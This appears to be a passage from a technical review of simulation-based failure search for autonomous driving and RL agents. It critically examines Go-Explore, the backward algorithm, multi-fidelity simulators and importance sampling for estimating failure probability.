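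$$W(c)\left(1 + \sum_{a}\left[w_a\left(\frac{1}{n_a(c)+\varepsilon_1}\right)^{p_a}+\varepsilon_2\right]\right),$$

where each $n_a(c)$ is one of three counts: how often the solver has chosen the cell, how often it has visited it, and how often it has chosen it since this last led to a new or improved cell. The weights $w_a$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so the third count has no effect. The exponent is 0.5 for all counts, and the small constants, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.00001$, prevent division by zero and keep every term positive.

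With these settings, the counts matter mainly before the solver first chooses a cell. The bracket is about 4.5 for a cell visited once but never chosen, 1.3 for one visited twice and chosen once, and 1.04 for one visited 100 times and chosen 100 times.

The factor $W(c)$ needed a new definition. In the version of Montezuma's Revenge with informative cells, it favoured the highest level reached, but a failure search has no levels. Koren and Kochenderfer use an estimate of the cell's value, which they update after each visit:

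$$v_c \leftarrow v_c + \frac{(r + \gamma v^*_{\text{child}}) - v_c}{N},$$

where $r$ is the cell's reward, $v^*_{\text{child}}$ is the highest value among the cells reached directly from it, $\gamma$ is the discount factor of 0.99, and $N$ is the number of visits. The estimate is a running average, and each change passes back to the earlier cells on the path.

They set $W(c) = v_c$ and say that the solver selects cells with high values more often. With AST's negative rewards, the printed formula does the opposite. After the solver divides all scores by their sum, a cell with a value of −100 is ten times as likely to be selected as one with −10, if their counts are equal. The released implementation, in the AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.go_explore*, avoids this by using

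$$W(c) = \frac{1}{\max(|v_c|, 1)},$$

which makes the cell with −10 ten times as likely. The code also gives a weight of zero to cells where a run has ended, so the solver doesn't waste time returning to them.

The value doesn't guide the search towards a first failure in either the paper's formula or the AST Toolbox code. In the formula, every safe run passes back the same large penalty, so cells at the same step differ only in the likelihood term. The code doesn't pass the penalty back, because a new cell starts with a value of zero and the update sends this zero to the previous cell, even if the new cell is the end of a safe run. The experiments may have used a different version of the code, but whichever version ran, the search for a first failure depended on random exploration from stored histories.

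### The crosswalk comparison

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with a tree search and a recurrent neural-network solver trained with PPO. They used three versions of the crosswalk scene, each lasting five seconds.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's starting distance from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Decisions (T) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time step | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.05 s |
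| Heuristic reward | final distance | none | none |
| Neural-network solver | finds the likeliest failure | finds none | finds none |
| Tree search | finds failures | finds likelier failures than Go-Explore | finds none |
| Go-Explore | finds the least likely failures | finds failures | finds failures |

In the easy version, the average disturbance leads to a collision, so the solvers differ mainly in how likely their failures are. The neural-network solver kept improving through all 100 iterations, while tree search and Go-Explore hardly improved after finding their first failure. In the other two versions, a collision requires unlikely disturbances. Go-Explore was the only solver to find one in the hard version, which is the main evidence for using it in long failure searches. When another solver also found a failure, Go-Explore's was never the most likely, so Koren and Kochenderfer refine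 its failures in a separate training phase.

They also report that Go-Explore's scores on the medium and hard versions are very similar after adjusting for the number of steps, and conclude that it handles longer horizons well. A simpler possible explanation is that Go-Explore draws its disturbances uniformly, so the average penalty for a draw is the same at every step, whatever the horizon. If the solver improves little after its first failure, its score per step will be about the same in both versions.

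### How strong the evidence is

Koren and Kochenderfer report one result for each solver in each version and don't mention repeated runs or random seeds. Chance has a large influence on such searches. The original algorithm, for example, succeeded in 57 of 100 runs. If two solvers each find a failure in half of their runs, there is a 25 per cent chance that only the first will find one in a single comparison.

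The neural-network solver had already failed in the medium version, so its failure in the hard version is not evidence about the effect of the horizon. Only tree search succeeded with 50 decisions and failed with 100. The evidence that a longer horizon makes the other solvers fail therefore comes from one tree search at each length, in a single scene.

These versions also differed in more than the length of their horizon. Each solver ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500, and Koren and Kochenderfer don't say whether this counts simulation steps or rollouts. Their later work suggests that it counts steps. In 2021, Koren and colleagues used a batch size of 5,000 and reported totals of 25,600 steps after 5 iterations, 57,200 after 10 and 112,000 after 20, which is between 5,100 and 5,700 steps per iteration. If the batch had counted rollouts, each rollout would have lasted only about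 one step. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), from the same group, also gives its batch size in time steps.

If the 2020 experiments used the same convention, each iteration contained about ten full rollouts with 50 decisions but only five with 100. Over the whole search, the neural-network solver would have had about 1,000 rollouts in the medium version and 500 in the hard one. Tree search could have lost even more. Documentation for the AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.algos.mcts module* gives the number of simulator calls as roughly

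$$n \times T^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of search iterations. With 50,000 calls, this allows 20 iterations at T = 50 and five at T = 100. If $n$ was 100 in both versions, tree search instead had about 250,000 calls in the medium version and a million in the hard one, far more than the other solvers. Its failure would then be stronger evidence for Go-Explore. Koren and Kochenderfer don't give enough detail to tell which happened.

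The hard version doubled the number of decisions and probably halved the number of rollouts. Halving the time step may also have made the same manoeuvre rarer by making random disturbances cancel each other more, as explained earlier. These changes make Go-Explore's success more impressive, but they mean the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

The neural-network solver was also poorly suited to searching without a heuristic. An entropy bonus might have slowed its drift towards steady walking before the first failure, but it had none. It was probably limited to 50,000 simulator steps, whereas the original neural-network solver needed 800,000 to converge even with the distance heuristic.

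A more serious gap is the lack of a random-sampling baseline. Go-Explore and the tree search's rollouts drew disturbances uniformly, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian distribution centred on zero does. Uniform sampling without an archive might also have found a collision within the same budget, so we can't tell from the experiment how much returning to stored histories contributed.

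The heuristic's weight in the easy version is uncertain too. A table gives it as 1,000 per metre, but the text gives 10,000. Ending a safe run 10 m away would therefore add either 10,000 or 100,000 to the fixed penalty of 100,000. The other two versions have no heuristic, so this disagreement doesn't affect them. The text also gives both the heuristic's weight and the fixed penalty for a safe run as negative numbers, which would turn the penalties in the printed reward into bonuses. This sign error affects all three versions, because they all use the fixed penalty.

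### Go-Explore on the combination lock

The 50-choice combination lock shows what an archive can and can't do without a heuristic reward. Suppose each cell records the number of correct choices made in a row from the start. The solver picks a stored cell at random, returns to it and makes one new choice. When the archive holds $k$ cells, the solver picks the most advanced one with probability $1/k$ and then has an even chance of choosing correctly, so it needs $2k$ attempts on average to add the next cell. Opening the lock takes

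$$2(1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 2{,}550$$

attempts on average, and only 100 if the solver always picks the most advanced cell. Random runs would need about 10¹⁵.

These cells make the lock easy because they show whether the choices so far were correct, which the silent lock never does. The reward is still sparse, but the designer has built that feedback into the archive.

If the cells contain only the step and the latest choice, as in Koren and Kochenderfer's method, there are only 100 of them. But a cell at step 30 can hold any of 2²⁹ histories, and only one could be the start of the correct sequence. Every wrong sequence produces the same result, so a failed run doesn't show whether the stored history is correct. If it is wrong, every run from that cell fails. Averaged over all possible combinations, a new sequence has only one chance in 2⁵⁰ of opening the lock, and the archive gives no advantage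 over systematically trying untested sequences.

The crosswalk is easier than the lock because many different sequences cause a collision. Some stored histories may already end with the pedestrian in a dangerous position, and the solver can try many continuations from there. It can't identify these histories, so it still needs random continuations to end in failure fairly often. A search with few cells can therefore still be hard.

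### Searching game maps for bugs

Later work has applied Go-Explore to other kinds of testing, including a test of a language-model agent in 2026. In *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) give a clearer test of exploration with informative cells. They looked for places in game maps that players can reach but shouldn't, such as the inside of a solid block, and for places that players should be able to reach but can't.

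Each stored position is a point on the map, and the archive accepts a new one if it is more than a metre from all the others. Sixteen agents share the archive. Every 128 steps each agent returns to a stored position, then moves at random. Lu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the position:

- The first favours positions with few visits.
- The second favours positions close to unvisited points on the navigation mesh, a map of walkable areas that the game already uses to steer its computer-controlled characters.
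- The third combines the two.

They tested these rules on three maps, running every experiment with four random seeds. They compared the rules with random movement from the start and with an agent trained using PPO and a novelty bonus from random network distillation.

On a small map of 100 by 100 metres, Go-Explore consistently found both bugs that the developers had planted. One let players climb the outer wall and fall off the map, and the other let them walk into a solid block. On a map of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres and a third map with difficult terrain, only Go-Explore reliably covered the navigation mesh. Covering the largest map took ten million steps, or about ten hours on one machine. That map has about 200 times the area of the small one but took about 50 times as many steps.

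On the largest map, the rule that used the navigation mesh covered the expected areas fastest but found far fewer distinct positions than the rules that counted visits. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend combining the mesh with visit counts. A search that follows the mesh closely can neglect places the designer didn't expect anyone to reach, where many of these bugs are.

Lu and colleagues also separated the effect of returning from that of exploring, which the crosswalk experiment didn't do. On the largest map, returning to stored positions chosen uniformly at random was already much better than always restarting from the beginning, and choosing them with the visit-count rule was better still. They then had the novelty-seeking agent return to stored positions in the same way. It covered more of the map than random movement at first but fell behind later, perhaps because the behaviour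 it had learned didn't suit new parts of the map. Most of the improvement therefore came from the archive, and simple exploration was enough.

This is stronger evidence for returning to stored positions than the crosswalk comparison, but the problem was easier. Every new position is progress for a game tester trying to cover the map, whereas a pedestrian in a new position may be no closer to a collision. The agents could also restore saved states and read their positions, which AST's basic interface doesn't allow. Lu and colleagues also had no likelihood term favouring ordinary behaviour.

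### What the designer still supplies

Go-Explore removes the need for a heuristic reward, but someone still has to decide which situations count as different. This choice had a large effect in Ecoffet and colleagues' experiments on Pitfall, an Atari game with 255 rooms and rare rewards. When the search compared situations using the greyscale images that had worked in Montezuma's Revenge, it reached only 22 rooms and found no reward, probably because many different situations looked the same. With 16 levels of brightness instead of eight, it reached up to 30 rooms before running out of memory. When it used the character's position and the room number instead of images, it visited all 255 rooms and collected about 70,000 points on average.

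A cell description is still less likely to mislead the solver than a distance reward. At the crosswalk, a designer could define cells by the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The archive would then separate a run with a stopped car next to the pedestrian from one with a fast car a few metres away, without ranking the first above the second. The designer chooses which differences matter but doesn't have to know which situations are closer to failure. Defining cells this way requires access to the positions and speeds. The AST Toolbox has an option to build cells from the simulator's state, but Koren and Kochenderfer don't report results with such cells, so the crosswalk experiments don't show how much these cells would help.

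Designers also have to choose the settings. Ecoffet and colleagues chose the size of the grey pictures, the number of brightness levels and the selection weights by trying many combinations and keeping the best. Koren and Kochenderfer reused the selection weights from Montezuma's Revenge. Testers can't tune a search this way on a mature system with no known failures, because they have no successful searches to compare. They could tune it on an earlier, weaker version, but settings that quickly find common failures may not suit the rare ones that remain.

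## The backward algorithm and training from a known failure

Go-Explore found crosswalk failures that the other solvers missed, but they were improbable, and the search hardly improved on them. A known failure makes further training much easier because the solver can start from situations only a few decisions before a collision. Salimans and Chen (2018) developed this method for video games in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, and later papers call it the backward algorithm. AST researchers have used it to find more likely failures and to carry failures over from a simulator that needs little compute to a more accurate one.

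### Starting near the end

The algorithm needs a demonstration, which is a known trajectory that succeeds. In a game this might be a recording of a human player, and in AST it is a run that ends in failure. Training then works as follows:

1. Start every rollout from a state near the end of the demonstration.
2. Train the solver with PPO or another standard algorithm, using the task's own reward.
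3. When at least 20 per cent of rollouts match or beat the demonstration's score from that point on, move the start a little earlier.
4. Repeat until the start reaches the beginning of the demonstration.

At each stage, the solver has already learned to finish from a slightly later position, so it needs to learn only a few new decisions. It gets no reward for copying the demonstration and can depart from it whenever another path scores higher.

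Salimans and Chen's network had a memory, so before each rollout they fed it the part of the demonstration just before the start point. This step matters even more for an AST solver whose only input is its own past disturbances. If it started halfway through a run with an empty memory, it would have no information about where the car and the pedestrian were.

Suppose someone has recorded the sequence that opens the 50-choice combination lock. The backward algorithm starts just before the last choice, where it has an even chance of success and needs two attempts on average. Once it has learned that choice, it starts one choice earlier and again needs about two. Learning all T choices takes about 2T attempts, or 100 for this lock, compared with about 10¹⁵ for random search. If the simulator can load saved states, the attempts take 2,550 steps in total, since they get longer as the start moves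 back. If it has to replay the recording before each attempt, the total is 5,000. Both totals grow with the square of T. Salimans and Chen measured the same quadratic growth on a similar task, in which a wrong choice ends the run, while ordinary training took exponentially longer.

This comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, because the recording already opens the lock and the solver could just replay it. Training from a known failure is useful only if something about the failure needs to change. The solver also has to be able to return to states along the demonstration. In a black-box simulator, it does this by replaying the disturbances, which works only if there is no uncontrolled randomness.

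### One demonstration or ten

In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded about 15 minutes of play worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. After 50 billion frames of training, their agent scored 74,500. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that they hadn't known reappears after a while. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, so they couldn't repeat it to see how reliable the method was.

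They found no settings that worked for the whole of Pitfall or Gravitar, another Atari game. One difficulty, as with derailment, was choosing how much randomness to use. The agent needs enough to discover alternatives, but with too much it can't match the demonstration from the beginning.

This balance is harder to strike in longer runs. If every decision has to be right, a 20 per cent success rate allows an error rate of 3.2 per cent per decision over 50 decisions, but only 0.16 per cent over 1,000. So although the backward algorithm removes the exponential search for a first success, training with it still gets harder as the horizon grows.

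Ecoffet and colleagues used the backward algorithm for Go-Explore's second phase. Training on Montezuma's Revenge succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts with one demonstration, and in all five attempts with ten demonstrations from separate searches. With ten, the solver picked a demonstration at random for each rollout and kept a separate start point for each demonstration.

This improvement could come from having more chances to succeed, because training succeeds as soon as the start point reaches the beginning of any one demonstration. If each demonstration had an independent 40 per cent chance of working, at least one of ten would work 99.4 per cent of the time. Ecoffet and colleagues also lowered the threshold for moving the start point, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, when they used several demonstrations, which may have helped.

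Ecoffet and colleagues' results on Pitfall suggest that the length of the demonstration matters too. Training failed on full-length demonstrations of up to 18,000 decisions but succeeded on ones cut to about 8,300. The agents trained on the shorter ones averaged 59,494 points, more than the best of those demonstrations had scored. But they used four demonstrations at a time when training on the shorter ones and only one when training on the full-length ones, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

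### Making a known failure more likely

In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer applied the algorithm to the failures from their three crosswalk scenarios. Many rollouts that start near the end of a failing run still result in a collision, so the solver can learn to make the disturbances more ordinary while keeping the collision, instead of moving towards runs without one.

To keep the amount of computation predictable, they changed one rule so that the solver trained for a small, fixed number of rounds at each start point and then moved to an earlier one, whether or not it had matched the demonstration.

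This refinement made all six failures that the three solvers had found more likely. In the easy scenario, where the best possible return is 0, the failures from tree search and the neural-network solver had returns close to 0 after refinement. Go-Explore's failure became substantially more likely, but was still less likely than the one the neural-network solver had found without refinement. In the medium scenario, tree search with refinement still produced a more likely failure than Go-Explore with refinement. Refinement also made Go-Explore's failure in the hard scenario more likely.

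The gains came from refinement that used more simulation than the original searches. It ran for as many iterations, but with a batch size of 5,000 instead of 500, which is probably about 500,000 simulator steps after a search of only 50,000. Koren and Kochenderfer didn't give the original solvers the same extra steps, and the neural-network solver was still improving in the easy scenario when its search ended.

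The results from the other two scenarios are more convincing. In those scenarios, the same type of network had found no failure when it started from the beginning, with the same training settings except for a smaller batch size. Starting from a known failure gave it rollouts with collisions to learn from, although the larger batches may also have helped.

### The pull towards the demonstration

Refinement tends to find failures that resemble the demonstration. In the three-step example, the unlikely collision, in which the pedestrian keeps pace and then turns back twice, has a return of −9.32. A more likely collision, in which the pedestrian keeps pace twice and then slows down, has a return of −2.62.

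Suppose the solver starts just before the third decision and learns to turn back there 90 per cent of the time. The start then moves to just before the second decision. The solver has not trained on that decision, so it picks each option equally often. If its second decision differs from the demonstration, it also picks each option equally often at the third. It therefore repeats the demonstration's collision in 30 per cent of rollouts and finds the more likely collision in 11 per cent.

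If all other rollouts are safe and receive a penalty of 10,000, both collisions score about 5,900 above average, and their scores differ by less than 7. PPO therefore reinforces each occurrence almost equally, so the demonstration's collision gets more reinforcement overall because it occurs 2.7 times as often. The likelihood term clearly influences training only once nearly every rollout ends in a collision, and by then the solver may have stopped sampling alternatives.

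Refining several different failures reduces this risk. Keeping the solver's choices random for longer also helps, but it makes a failure harder to reach from the earlier start points.

### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

An accurate simulator models the sensors and the vehicle's motion in detail and runs the complete driving software, so thousands of rollouts can take too long. In 2021, Koren and colleagues proposed first searching for a failure in a faster, less accurate simulator, then using that failure as the demonstration in the accurate one.

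To do this, they replay the cheap simulator's disturbances in the accurate simulator, where the car may now stop in time. The demonstration then has no failure for the solver to match, so they changed the rules:

- The solver moves the start earlier as soon as a batch of rollouts contains any failure.
- Each start point has a maximum number of training rounds. If the solver reaches it without a failure, it moves the start earlier anyway.
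- After five such moves in a row, the solver rejects the demonstration as spurious, meaning that the failure came from the cheap simulator's inaccuracy.

If a training stage is unsuccessful, it makes sense to start the next one from an earlier point in the known failure, because the solver then has more decisions it can change. Koren and colleagues found that the last part of a failure from a low-fidelity simulator was sometimes too different from any high-fidelity failure for the solver to repair.

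They expect spurious failures to add little computation, because the first rollouts are short and many spurious failures should be detectable early. But they report neither an experiment in which the algorithm rejected one nor the maximum number of rounds, which largely determines the added computation.

### Four differences between simulators

They tested the method on four versions of the crosswalk, each with a different gap between the two simulators:

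- Time step: the cheap simulator makes 10 decisions of half a second each, and the accurate one makes 50 of a tenth of a second. The demonstration repeats each cheap disturbance five times.
- Dynamics: the cheap simulator rounds every position, speed and other state variable to one decimal place.
- Tracker: the cheap simulator leaves out the filter that smooths the car's measurements of the pedestrian.
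- Perception: the accurate simulator has 30 laser beams, from which the car builds a map of moving objects. The cheap one is the ordinary crosswalk simulator.

The table gives the number of simulator steps each search took to find a failure. In the runs with a loaded policy, the solver started with the network it had trained in the low-fidelity simulator instead of a new one.

| Difference | Cheap simulator | Accurate, direct search | Accurate, backward algorithm | Accurate, backward with loaded policy |
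|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Dynamics | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

With a new network, the backward algorithm needed between 5 and 44 per cent as many steps in the accurate simulator as direct search. The failures it found also had returns 3 to 25 per cent higher in every case. Loading a trained policy instead of starting with a new network reduced the number of steps further where it was possible. It was not possible in the perception case, because the two simulators use disturbances with different numbers of components.

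Koren and colleagues report one number for each condition and no spread over random seeds, so chance may explain some of the differences. The table also makes the loaded policies look more reliable than they were, because in several trials outside these case studies, a loaded policy found no failure but a new network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the old policy had settled on a narrow range of disturbances and explored too little. They recommend trying the loaded policy first and training a new network if it finds no failure, which adds the computation used in the first attempt to the total.

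It is also unclear what the step counts include. The totals of 2,750 and 2,840 are smaller than the stated batch size of 5,000, so either those searches stopped partway through a batch or the counts leave out some steps, such as replays of the demonstration. In a run of 50 decisions, rollouts spread evenly over the start points would replay 20 steps for every 30 new ones. Counting those replays would raise the time-step result from 19,760 to about 33,000, still below the 44,800 steps of direct search.

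The direct searches all succeeded, so none of these cases shows what happens when ordinary training can't find a failure. The backward algorithm can't find the first failure itself, so if the low-fidelity simulator also poses a hard-exploration problem, testers need another method there, such as Go-Explore.

### When the total cost falls

Saving accurate steps lowers the total cost only if the cheap steps are cheap enough. Let $D$ be the number of steps in a direct search, $B$ the accurate steps in the backward algorithm, $L$ the steps in the cheap simulator, and $c$ the cost of a cheap step as a share of an accurate one. The two-stage method costs less if

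$$cL + B < D, \quad \text{or} \quad c < \frac{D-B}{L}.$$

With a new network, the method saves compute only if a step in the less accurate simulator takes less than 98 per cent of the compute of an accurate step in the time-step case, 59 per cent in the dynamics case and 23 per cent in the tracker case. In the perception case the limit is 129 per cent, so the method would have saved compute even if a step had taken the same amount in both simulators. A loaded policy raises the limit to 77 per cent for dynamics and 38 per cent for the tracker.

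The tracker case has the strictest limit because its simpler simulator was harder to search. The search there took 2.5 times as many steps as direct search in the accurate simulator.

Koren and colleagues also tried the method on DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed commercial driving simulator. They trained the solver for 265,450 steps in the ordinary crosswalk simulator, then found a failure in DriveSim after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps, as in the time-step case, would take about 110 hours.

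They didn't run a direct search in DriveSim, so the time saved is unknown. If a direct search had needed 44,800 steps, the two-stage method would have taken less time as long as a step in the crosswalk simulator took less than about 1.4 seconds. The crosswalk simulator should easily be that fast, since it only moves a car and a pedestrian and filters a few measurements. The trial therefore shows that the method is practical on a slow simulator, but it still tested the simple car controller from the crosswalk experiments.

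### Choosing a simulator for each test

Other methods switch simulators during the search instead of carrying over one finished failure. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a reinforcement learning solver that passes information in both directions between simulators and tracks which parts of what it has learned are reliable. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses a statistical model of earlier tests to choose new ones, to try to reduce the number of runs in the high-fidelity simulator.

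No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the backward algorithm to failure search. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) also uses one simulator that needs little compute and one that is accurate, but it sets up each test before it starts instead of selecting disturbances at every step. Its evolutionary search combines and varies the most promising earlier tests, and it relies on heuristics such as the smallest distance between vehicles.

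For each new test, a classifier predicts whether the two simulators would agree on the outcome. If its confidence in agreement is high, the test runs in the faster simulator, and otherwise in the accurate one. To train the classifier, Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 tests in both simulators. They then compared this search with one that used only the accurate simulator, giving both the same amount of time and running each six times. The table shows the average number of failures, all confirmed in the accurate simulator.

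| Scenario | Accurate simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 76 | 247 |
| Another vehicle cutting in | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a busy highway | 16 | 44 |

Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier for the improvement, but their own check suggests that it explains only part of it. In the highway scenario, SimFusion found 2.7 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, but only 22 per cent more than a search that picked a simulator at random for each test. The random search must have found about 2.2 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, so most of the gain came from mixing the two simulators.

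Their simulators also give realistic speed ratios for the calculation above. The faster simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the accurate ones. With a ratio of 1.8, the backward algorithm with a new network would have reduced total computing time in the dynamics case by about 4 per cent. In the tracker case, it would have taken about 4 per cent more computing time than direct search even with a ratio of 4.

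### Failures that the cheap simulator misses

A search that begins in a low-fidelity simulator can miss failures that don't occur there. In Sorokin and colleagues' paired tests, the two simulators gave the same outcome 78.5 per cent of the time for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for the other, mostly on safe runs. Only 1.7 per cent of tests failed in both simulators. When the outcomes differed, the failure was usually in the high-fidelity simulator. SimFusion missed some of these failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and repeated them in the high-fidelity one, where 20 per cent failed in the braking scenario and 16 per cent in the highway scenario.

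The backward algorithm is less vulnerable to such disagreements than these figures suggest, because it doesn't require the same test to fail in both simulators. It can start from a failure in the low-fidelity simulator and alter the disturbances until the high-fidelity simulator fails too. But it needs a similar failure to exist in the low-fidelity simulator, and there may be none if the defect lies in a component that this simulator leaves out.

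The perception case illustrates this risk. The demonstration contained only the pedestrian's movements, with the sensor noise set to zero, because the less accurate simulator had no laser sensor. The solver could add noise during training, but it started from a collision that the pedestrian's movements had caused. That starting point could draw it away from failures that depend mainly on the laser sensor, which only the accurate simulator can reveal.

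Spurious failures are common too. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares searches for failures of lane-keeping systems. On average, 47 per cent of the failures found with a single simulator were valid, compared with 70 per cent when the search used several simulators together. Those simulators differ from the ones used for the crosswalk scenario, but the result suggests that many demonstrations from a low-fidelity simulator could be spurious.

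Koren and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a failure found in a faster, less accurate simulator could make some failures in the accurate simulator harder to find. They argue that AST aims to find a likely and instructive failure, not to estimate the total probability of failure, and that the backward algorithm found more likely failures than direct search in all four case studies. This is a reasonable defence when engineers want a defect to fix, but it doesn't show that the method missed nothing important. Koren and colleagues also warn that the same bias could be a critical flaw when estimating the probability of failure, because it could make the system look much safer than it is.

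## Learning the probability of failure

The backward algorithm can turn one known failure into a more likely one. But to estimate how often a system fails, engineers need a sampler that can produce every failure, with a known correction for each. Reinforcement learning can help build one because the probability of failure is a value function, and many learning algorithms already estimate value functions.

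### Failure probability as a value function

Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in the failure set E if the environment draws all the remaining disturbances from its ordinary model $p$. If the disturbances account for all the randomness in the simulator, then

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in E \\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended outside } E \\ \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, V(s'_x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

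where $s'_x$ is the state that follows disturbance $x$. The state has to include the number of decisions left, since a run with more time has more chances to fail. The value at the start state is $P_{\text{fail}}$.

$V$ is the value function of a solver that draws its disturbances from $p$ and receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its recursion averages over the disturbances at each step, which adds up the probabilities of all failing runs, whereas AST picks the best disturbance at each step and so finds the probability of only one failing run.

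### The ideal sampling rule

Anyone who knew $V$ could sample failures directly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$, given that the run later fails, is

$$q^*(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, V(s'_x)}{V(s)}.$$

The recursion guarantees that these probabilities add up to 1. The importance weight of a run with $n$ decisions is the product of the ratios $p/q^*$, and almost everything in it cancels:

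$$w = \frac{V(s_0)}{V(s_1)} \times \frac{V(s_1)}{V(s_2)} \times \dots \times \frac{V(s_{n-1})}{V(s_n)} = \frac{V(s_0)}{V(s_n)}.$$

The rule gives zero probability to any disturbance that leads to a state with $V = 0$, so every run ends in E, where $V(s_n) = 1$. Each run therefore has the weight $V(s_0)$, which is the probability of failure. This is the zero-variance distribution mentioned earlier, built one disturbance at a time, so a single run is enough to give the exact probability.

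An example with invented numbers shows the rule at work. A drone flies for three steps, meets a gust with probability 0.1 at each, and crashes at its second gust. Working backwards:

- With one gust behind it and one step left, the drone crashes with probability 0.1.
- With one gust behind it and two steps left, $V = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.
- With no gust so far and two steps left, it needs both, so $V = 0.01$.
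- At the start, $V = 0.1 \times 0.19 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.028$.

The sampler should draw the first gust with probability $0.1 \times 0.19 / 0.028 = 0.68$ instead of 0.1. If that gust comes, the sampler should draw the second with probability 0.53. If the first step is calm, only two gusts in a row can still cause a crash, so the sampler should draw both with certainty.

| Failing run | Probability under p | Probability under q* | Weight |
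|---|---|---|---|
| gust, gust | 0.010 | 0.357 | 0.028 |
| gust, calm, gust | 0.009 | 0.321 | 0.028 |
| calm, gust, gust | 0.009 | 0.321 | 0.028 |

Random sampling would need about 3,500 runs to reach a relative error of 10 per cent.

A learned $V$ will contain errors, but most of them only make the weights uneven. The average stays correct as long as the sampler can still produce every failure. Wrongly learning a value of 0 is worse, because the sampler then never produces the failures that pass through that state. Suppose the learned value after a calm first step is 0. The sampler then always starts with a gust, never produces the third run in the table, and gives every run a weight of 0.019. The average over ten thousand runs would still be 0.019, which is a third too low, so agreement between samples doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

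### Learning V before the first failure

The drone has so few states that we can calculate $V$ by hand. For somewhat larger systems, a computer can calculate it by dynamic programming, sometimes after dividing a traffic scene into parts. For a full driving simulator, a solver has to learn $V$ from runs, and until one of them fails, every run pushes its estimate of $V$ toward zero. The solver therefore has to find failures before it can learn the function that is supposed to help find them. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, call a version of this a chicken-and-egg problem.

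Researchers have got around this problem either by collecting failures from a weaker system or by approaching failure in stages, through runs that go badly without failing. The staged methods need a way to tell which safe runs went badly, and a failure flag doesn't provide one.

### Failures from weaker agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning fails more often early in training than at the end. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used these early failures to test the finished agent. They trained a network to predict failure from the start condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Training the agent had already produced most of the data.

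Uesato and colleagues' solver chooses only the start condition. It draws 1,000 or 10,000 candidates from the ordinary distribution, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. They tried it on two tasks. In one, an agent drives a simulated car round randomly shaped tracks, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the other, an agent has to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The first two rows of the table give the median over five agents, and the last two give the number of runs needed to estimate the true probability of failure to within a factor of three in 95 per cent of attempts.

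| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the probability, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the probability, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one humanoid failure, random testing would have needed more runs than training did.

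The predictor helped much less with estimating the probability of failure, where it improved efficiency by a factor of about 14 for driving and 34 for the humanoid. An estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can concentrate on the most dangerous starting conditions.

The ideal rule also changes when the solver controls only the start. If $f(x)$ is the probability that a run from start $x$ fails, Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate has the lowest variance when

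$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The square root matters because drawing starts in proportion to $p(x) f(x)$ would be no better than random testing if every start can fail. The variance depends on the sum of $p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$ over all starts, and this sum equals $P_{\text{fail}}$ both when $q = p$ and when $q$ is proportional to $p(x) f(x)$. Suppose there are two equally common starts, one failing in 1 per cent of runs and the other in 0.01 per cent. The square-root rule draws the first ten times as often as the second, which makes the sum 40 per cent smaller than under random testing. When the solver controls all the randomness, each complete run either fails or doesn't, so $f$ is 0 or 1 and the square root makes no difference.

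This method needs no heuristic reward. It also avoids the long horizon, because the solver makes only one choice even though a driving run lasts up to 3,600 steps. However, it assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, $f$ is the product of two factors, the difficulty of the start and the weakness of the agent. The network can then learn the first factor from weak agents, and errors in the second cancel out. But if training removes the early failures and leaves different ones, the predictor makes the solver choose the wrong starts.

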